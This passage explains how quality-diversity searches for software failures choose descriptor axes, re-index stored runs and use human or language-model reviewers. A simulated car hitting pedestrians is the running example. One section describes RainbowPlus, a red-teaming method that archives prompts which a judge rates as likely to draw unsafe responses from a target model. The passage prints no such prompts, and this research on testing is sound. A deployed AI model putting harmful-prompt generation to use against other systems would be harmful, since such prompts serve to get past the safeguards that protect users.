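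The user still writes the list of measurements, and the outer search can only recombine them. The best axes may also be hard to read. *On the use of feature-maps and parameter control for improved quality-diversity meta-evolution* (2021), an earlier experiment by the same two researchers with a simulated robot arm, compared three ways of building axes. Axes built by neural networks scored 15 times as high as weighted sums of the measurements. Single measurements picked from the list, which keep their names, scored 3 times as high as the weighted sums.

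### What an ensemble costs in tests

Nobody appears to have published a test in 2025 or 2026 of a descriptor ensemble in a search for failures. The recent robot search by Zhao and colleagues has a similar purpose but uses a single archive. It rewards each new scene for how much its failure rate exceeds that of earlier scenes that produced similar activity in the policy, so the same descriptor determines both what the archive keeps and how the search is rewarded.

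The choice of axes can greatly change how many failures a search finds. In an older study, Zohdinasab and colleagues ran DeepHyperion separately with three pairs of axes on the program that reads handwritten digits. It found about 7,300 failing images in an hour with tilt and boldness as axes, and about 1,200 with tilt and gaps in the strokes. For the simulated car, five pairs gave between 140 and 213 failures on average, with large differences between repetitions. The study doesn't report whether the failures found with one pair would have been kept in another pair's archive.

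Each of the car searches took ten hours, so trying all five pairs once takes 50. One search that offered every run to five archives would take little more than ten hours, because computing a few extra numbers takes almost no time compared with a driving simulation. But the search would have to divide its parents among five archives and would probably explore each less thoroughly. Taking turns divides the available tests even more severely. The 5,000 tests that Mazouni and colleagues allowed would leave nine archives about 560 each. An outer search takes more computing than most testers have. Bossens and Tarapore needed 12 million simulated runs for their six-legged robot, which kept 40 processors busy for about 300 hours.

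### Choosing descriptors that disagree

A team that can run only two or three archives wants descriptors with different blind spots. Choosing descriptors for low correlation can exclude the axis that matters. Suppose the pedestrian team considers adding the car's speed at contact. Approach speeds average 40 km/h with a standard deviation of 10. Late-braking cars hit at 80 per cent of their approach speed, and cars that stop and move off again hit at 4 km/h. The correlation between approach speed and contact speed is then about 0.64, higher than the average in Cazenille's four hand-designed archives that shared their runs. Yet the two speeds together separate the causes almost perfectly, because the runs where the car stops and moves off again all lie far from the line that the late-braking runs follow.

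Counting disagreements between archives has the opposite weakness. In a cell with 18 late-braking runs and 2 B runs, an axis for whether the car had stopped separates 36 of the 190 possible pairs, or 19 per cent. An axis for the pedestrian's coat colour separates about 90 per cent if ten colours are equally common, but the team learns nothing about the software from it.

*Autonomously Acquiring Robot Manipulation Skills with Language-Driven Quality-Diversity* avoids the choice by sampling many descriptors and fitness functions. This widens the range of axes, but only within what the simulator records. Computing the second descriptor from different raw data would probably help a failure archive more. If the first uses the car's movements, the second could use the driving software's changing classification of the pedestrian, which would have distinguished the Tempe crash from an ordinary late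 stop. Someone who hasn't seen the first list of hazards could write the second descriptor.

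## What can re-indexing and human review recover after the search?

If a team suspects after the search that an axis is missing, someone can watch a few of the recorded runs, notice a difference that no axis measures, and write a function to compute it. The team then re-indexes the stored runs by computing the new descriptor for each one and sorting them all again, and restarts the search with the new axis. AURORA also recomputes its descriptors, but only for runs still in its archive, and no person decides what to look for.

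A level editor for adventure games already contains most of this loop. In *Empowering Quality Diversity in Dungeon Design with Interactive Constrained MAP-Elites* (2019), MAP-Elites suggests rooms while a designer draws one. The designer picks two axes from a list of five, such as symmetry, and can change them at any time. When the axes change, the program builds new cells, sorts the stored rooms into them and continues the search. In *Interactive Constrained MAP-Elites* (2020), Alvarez, Dahlskog and colleagues extended the list to seven axes, including an estimate of how forgiving a room is.

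Rooms are easier to re-index than test runs because a room's tiles are a complete record of it. The program can compute any new axis from the tiles, whereas a test run is lost unless somebody logged it. The designer also chooses axes from a list that the editor's developers wrote, so the editor doesn't help with an axis that nobody has thought of.

### Sorting the pedestrian failures again

In the pedestrian example, cause B (the car stops, then moves off again) accounts for 200 of the 2,000 failures, and the archive kept about 10 of those at best. Suppose a reviewer replays one and sees the car stop first. The team could proceed like this:

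1. Turn the difference into a number. Here it is the time from the car's first stop, after the pedestrian steps off the kerb, to the impact.
2. Compute the number for every stored failure. Give runs without a value their own label, not a zero.
3. Replay a few runs with high, low and missing values to check that the number measures what the reviewer saw.
4. Build a new grid that includes the new axis, and take its range from the stored values.
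5. Sort all the stored runs into the new grid and pick an elite for each cell.
6. Restart the search from the new archive, and keep the old one for comparison.

The number in step 1 is

T = (time of impact) − (time of first stop).

A car that brakes too late hits the pedestrian before it stops, so T is negative, or has no value if the recording ends at the impact. If the car stops and then moves off, T is positive, so the sign of T is enough to separate the two causes.

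The team can compute T only if logging continued after the stop. If the simulator ends a test as soon as the car is stationary, B collisions never happen and the runs count as passes. If the simulation continues but the position log ends at the stop, a separate collision sensor may still report the impact. The team would then have 200 failures whose logs show a car standing still in front of a pedestrian. It couldn't compute T, but an attentive engineer might notice that the position logs conflict with the reported collisions.

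### What the team has to store

Adding the sign of T as a third axis doubles the grid to 200 cells, 100 of them for collisions after a stop. How many of those 100 the team can fill without new tests depends on what it stored.

| What the team kept | Runs | Cells filled with B, same severities | Cells filled with B, late braking always worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| The elite of each cell | 100 | 10 | 0 |
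| The five most severe runs per cell | 500 | 45 | 0 |
| Five random runs per cell | 500 | 45 | 45 |
| Every failing run | 2,000 | 100 | 100 |

With five runs from a cell that received 18 late-braking failures and 2 B failures, the chance of having at least one B run is

1 − (15 × 14)/(20 × 19) ≈ 0.45,

if severity doesn't influence the choice. Keeping five random runs takes no more space than keeping the five worst, and it preserves mild failures. The program can do this without knowing how many runs will arrive. It stores the first five, then keeps the nth run with probability 5/n and lets it replace one of the five at random. The most severe run should have a place of its own.

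Keeping every failure takes little storage if the log contains only numbers. A 20-second run with 20 quantities recorded ten times a second takes up about 32 kilobytes at 8 bytes per number, so 2,000 runs need 64 megabytes. Camera recordings are much larger. A team that doesn't have room for them can store what it needs to repeat a run: the test case, the random seeds, and the exact versions and settings of the simulator and the driving software.

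Repeating runs is slow. Zohdinasab and colleagues report that their driving simulations took several minutes each. At three minutes per run, repeating 2,000 failures would take 100 hours. Re-indexing stored results can be much faster: Bossens and Tarapore needed an average of six seconds to build a new map from about five million stored solutions. A repeated run may differ from the original if the simulator's timing varies, so the team should check that the outcome and severity match before using the new log.

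If the team repaired the braking halfway through testing, the log mixes failures from two versions of the software, and the new grid may show late braking in cells where the current version no longer fails. Rerunning the stored test cases on the current version before the search restarts removes those entries.

Bossens and Tarapore's database saves space by leaving out data that re-indexing could use. Each entry holds a robot's controller, a list of measurements and a fitness, but no recording of the movement, so a new measurement would mean running the controller again. The database also groups solutions into coarse compartments, and when one is full, it drops the solution with the lowest fitness. This makes sense for a robot arm, where low fitness means a poor movement, but in a failure log it would remove the mildest failures first, and late braking could push out cause B a second time.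 The level editor also keeps only up to 25 rooms per cell and discards the worst when there are more, so changing the axes re-sorts only the rooms that remain.

Some passing runs are worth storing too, because a log of failures leaves out near misses. With a new axis for stopping, the near miss described earlier, in which the stopped car crept forward but touched nobody, would be a good starting point for finding more B collisions.

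### Keeping every successful prompt

Among red-teaming systems, *RainbowPlus* comes closest to a complete log. A judge model estimates the probability that a response is unsafe, and each archive cell keeps every prompt that scores above 0.6. After 1,000 iterations against Ministral 8B, the archive held an average of 10,418 prompts, about 104 per cell, compared with 100 in total for the original Rainbow Teaming method. RainbowPlus also stores the responses, so a team could re-sort the prompts by what the target model wrote without querying it again.

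The extra prompts may be less varied than their number suggests. Both methods scored about 0.84 on a measure of how little the prompts' wording overlaps, but the RainbowPlus score comes from a version with one prompt per cell, so it doesn't show whether the other 10,000 or so prompts exploit new weaknesses or repeat old ones. Comparing every pair among all 10,418 prompts would take about 54 million comparisons, against 4,950 for 100 prompts.

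The threshold also removes evidence, because a prompt whose response the judge wrongly rates as safe never enters the archive. Correcting the judge later means running those tests again. RainbowPlus lists the hand-set axes as a limitation and proposes choosing them automatically in future. Until then, someone has to look within each cell for differences the axes don't measure, and 104 prompts per cell is a lot to read.

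### Failures that were never in the log

Re-indexing can't recover a failure that the search never produced. If cause B requires a pedestrian who pauses and no test case includes one, the half of the new grid for collisions after a stop stays empty.

Re-sorting can do little with a short log, as Zohdinasab and colleagues' comparison of DeepHyperion with an earlier tool, DeepJanus, shows. After both tools had finished, the researchers sorted the tests from each into the same maps. On the map of lane position and steering variation, DeepHyperion had failures in 53 cells on average and DeepJanus in about 5. DeepJanus had found only 5.2 failures per run, so no choice of axes could have spread them over many more cells.

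Restarting the search can fill some of the gaps. In one of the level editor's grids, eight cells were empty after 3,722 rounds and only one after 7,088. But the editor could already place any tile anywhere in a room, whereas the pedestrian team would have to extend its test cases before restarting.

Any runs with cause B in the log come from a search that didn't reward longer pauses, so most of them may have similar, short pauses. Their share of the log, one in ten, also doesn't measure how often the car would make this mistake in traffic.

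### How reviewers find a feature

Re-indexing starts with somebody noticing an unlisted feature, and Zohdinasab and colleagues designed their procedure for choosing DeepHyperion's features to help with that. Each viewer rated a road or a digit and could add a feature to the list. The procedure also allows viewers to see what the system did with the input, such as the path the car took.

The raters added digit tilt only when they met to discuss their disagreements. With tilt and boldness as axes, DeepHyperion found failures in over 250 more cells than the next-best tool. A feature that nobody wrote down while working alone can therefore be a useful axis, though tilt may simply be easy for the search to vary. The raters were preparing a search, but a team could follow the same steps with a sample of stored failures.

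In *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior*, Rempe, Philion and colleagues (2021) looked for groups among the failures after generating them. Their method, STRIVE, changes the other vehicles' movements in recorded traffic until one of them collides with the car under test. From fewer than 500 starting scenes, it caused collisions in 43.7 per cent (at most about 220) for a car that replays its recorded path and in 27.4 per cent (at most about 140) for a car that follows rules.

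The researchers described each collision by the other vehicle's direction and heading, both relative to the car at the moment of contact. The k-means algorithm sorted the collisions into ten groups, and the researchers looked at each group and named it, for example "Head On" or "Behind". They then tried many settings of the rule-based car. Most head-on and rear collisions happened whatever the setting, and they traced this to the car's inability to change lanes.

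The groups made the fault easy to see, but Rempe and colleagues had built this car and already knew that it couldn't change lanes, so the experiment is weak evidence that people can discover an unknown fault this way. The two features also describe only the moment of contact. A late-braking crash and a crash after a stop would be in the same group if the angles matched, and a reviewer would have to watch several crashes in the group to notice the difference.

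### Do people describe groups of failures correctly?

In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested how well people can tell what a group of failures has in common. They trained a model to detect objects in photographs and used two algorithms, DOMINO and PlaneSpot, to find groups of similar photos on which it did badly. For comparison, they made other groups from randomly chosen errors. Fifteen computer-science students each saw 12 groups of 20 photos and described where the model fails.

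The researchers then collected photos that matched each description and measured the model's accuracy on them. They counted a description as correct if

(accuracy on all photos of the object) − (accuracy on photos that match the description) > 0.2.

Enough matching photos were found to check 136 of the 180 descriptions, and 70 of these (51 per cent) were correct. The rate was 73 per cent for DOMINO's groups, 49 per cent for PlaneSpot's and 35 per cent for random errors. Only the difference between DOMINO and random errors was statistically significant.

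The descriptions that fitted their group best were no more reliable than descriptions overall. Those that covered at least 15 of the 20 photos were correct 60 per cent of the time, against 61 per cent for all descriptions of the algorithms' groups. Johnson and colleagues suspect that the algorithms pick out the errors within a category. For example, a group might show many failures on broccoli on pizza, although the model recognises most other photos of it.

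The risk of mistaking a common feature for a cause of failure is greatest when an archive holds only failures. A reviewer who sees ten crashes at dusk may conclude that dusk caused them, even if every test took place at dusk. Before adding an axis for a feature, the team should compare failure rates in runs with and without it, which is another reason to store some passes.

Reviewers also disagreed. Three students described each group, and their descriptions were all equivalent for only 25 per cent of the groups from the two algorithms and all different for 30 per cent. This would be a problem for a team that wants one official label per cell, but a team looking for missing axes can treat each description as a candidate feature and, with a full log, compute all of them in minutes. The results may not transfer exactly, because a photo of a giraffe is easier to take in than a 20-second driving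 run, and the students weren't specialists in the systems they were judging.

People agree much more when they receive the categories in advance. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), two raters sorted 30 errors by automatic judges into seven written categories and agreed on 29. The researchers attribute this to definitions that refer to concrete, observable behaviour. In *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025), two experts coded 330 cases by type of failure. Their average kappa was 0.76, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. These results help a team write a clear definition once it has found a feature. Like the volunteers' agreement on EvoRiskBench's categories, they can't show that the list of categories is complete.

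### Language models as reviewers

A language model can read every run in the log, which no person has time to do. Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal (2025), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs*, used Gemini 2.5 Pro to explain each failure from images and a second model to group the explanations. The second model grouped them several times, with differently worded instructions, and then merged the results. It also flagged runs that fitted no group, which Gupta and colleagues suggest may be rare or new kinds of failure.

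The researchers compared the model's explanations of robot failures in kitchen tasks with those of experts. The model's explanation matched the expert's in 76 per cent of 100 simulated videos and 57 per cent of 30 videos of a real robot. Four other models matched the experts in 10 to 46 per cent of the simulated videos. The researchers used another language model to determine whether two explanations matched, so these figures also depend on its accuracy.

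The method starts at the moment of failure and moves backwards and forwards through the recording, keeping an image only if it looks different enough from the last one kept. When the researchers took images at fixed intervals instead, agreement on the real videos fell from 57 to about 43 per cent. Keeping some images from after the failure also helps in cases like the Cruise accident, where the second half of the harm came after the first contact.

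However, this way of choosing images could hide cause B. While a car stands still, successive images look almost the same, so the method would keep only one or two, and a ten-second stop would look much like a moment of slow driving. If the stop isn't apparent from the images kept, the model will miss it in all 200 runs. Adding the car's recorded speed to the model's input would probably prevent this, but someone would have to think of adding it.

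Other evidence suggests that models can be poor judges of why something failed. In *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026), two people independently sorted failures in language models' reasoning and agreed with a kappa of 0.659. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's agreement with the same people gave a kappa between 0.064 and 0.090, and Qwen2.5-32b's was below zero. The two people put about 41 per cent of the failures in the category "Collapse", while Qwen put 13 per cent there. The models followed the study's original instructions, and different ones might have worked better.

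A team can still use a model to propose features, because a wrong proposal does little harm if the team checks it against the log. Using a model's labels directly as an axis is riskier. If the labels are close to random, they divide the log into cells that falsely appear to be different kinds of failure.

### How many runs should a reviewer open?

People can watch only a sample, and the sample may contain nothing unusual. Suppose the two causes are equally severe and 10 of the 100 cells in the pedestrian archive hold B runs. A reviewer who opens 10 cells at random misses all of them with probability

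(90/100) × (89/99) × … × (81/91) ≈ 0.33.

The reviewer has to open 25 cells to bring this below 5 per cent. If B crashes are a little milder, perhaps only one cell holds a B run, and a reviewer who opens 10 cells misses it nine times out of ten.

Severity does not affect which failures are chosen when the sample is drawn at random from the log. A sample of ten has a 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35 probability of containing no failure from cause B, and the sample of 29 calculated earlier has a probability of 0.05. These probabilities hold even if late braking is always worse and none of the 100 elites is a B run.

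These figures assume that the reviewer recognises a B run on seeing it. A reviewer who shares the tester's hypotheses may not, because a car that hits a pedestrian looks like a car that braked too late to someone who expects late braking. Suppose half of all reviewers would notice the stop and the other half wouldn't. One reviewer who opens 29 random failures then finds cause B with probability 0.5 × 0.95 ≈ 0.48, and opening hundreds more can't raise this above 0.5. Two independent reviewers with separate samples reach

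1 − 0.525² ≈ 0.72.

A second reviewer adds much less if both reviewers wrote the axes together. Someone from outside the team, such as a professional driver or an engineer from another project, is more likely to see a different problem in the same recording.

Reviewers should describe each run in their own words before they see the cell's label, its severity score or the team's list of hazards, because all of these suggest what to look for. The descriptions can be tested afterwards. Most tools search for further examples that resemble the ones behind a hypothesis, and Johnson and colleagues suggest also searching for examples that contradict it.

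Showing two runs from the same cell side by side makes an unmeasured difference easier to spot, because the runs already have similar speeds and angles. In the example, 19 per cent of the pairs in a cell mix the two causes, so a reviewer who watches one pair from each of ten cells has about an 88 per cent chance of seeing at least one mixed pair. If each run lasts 20 seconds, watching all 20 once takes about seven minutes, and the reviewer can spend the rest of the hour replaying the pairs that look different.
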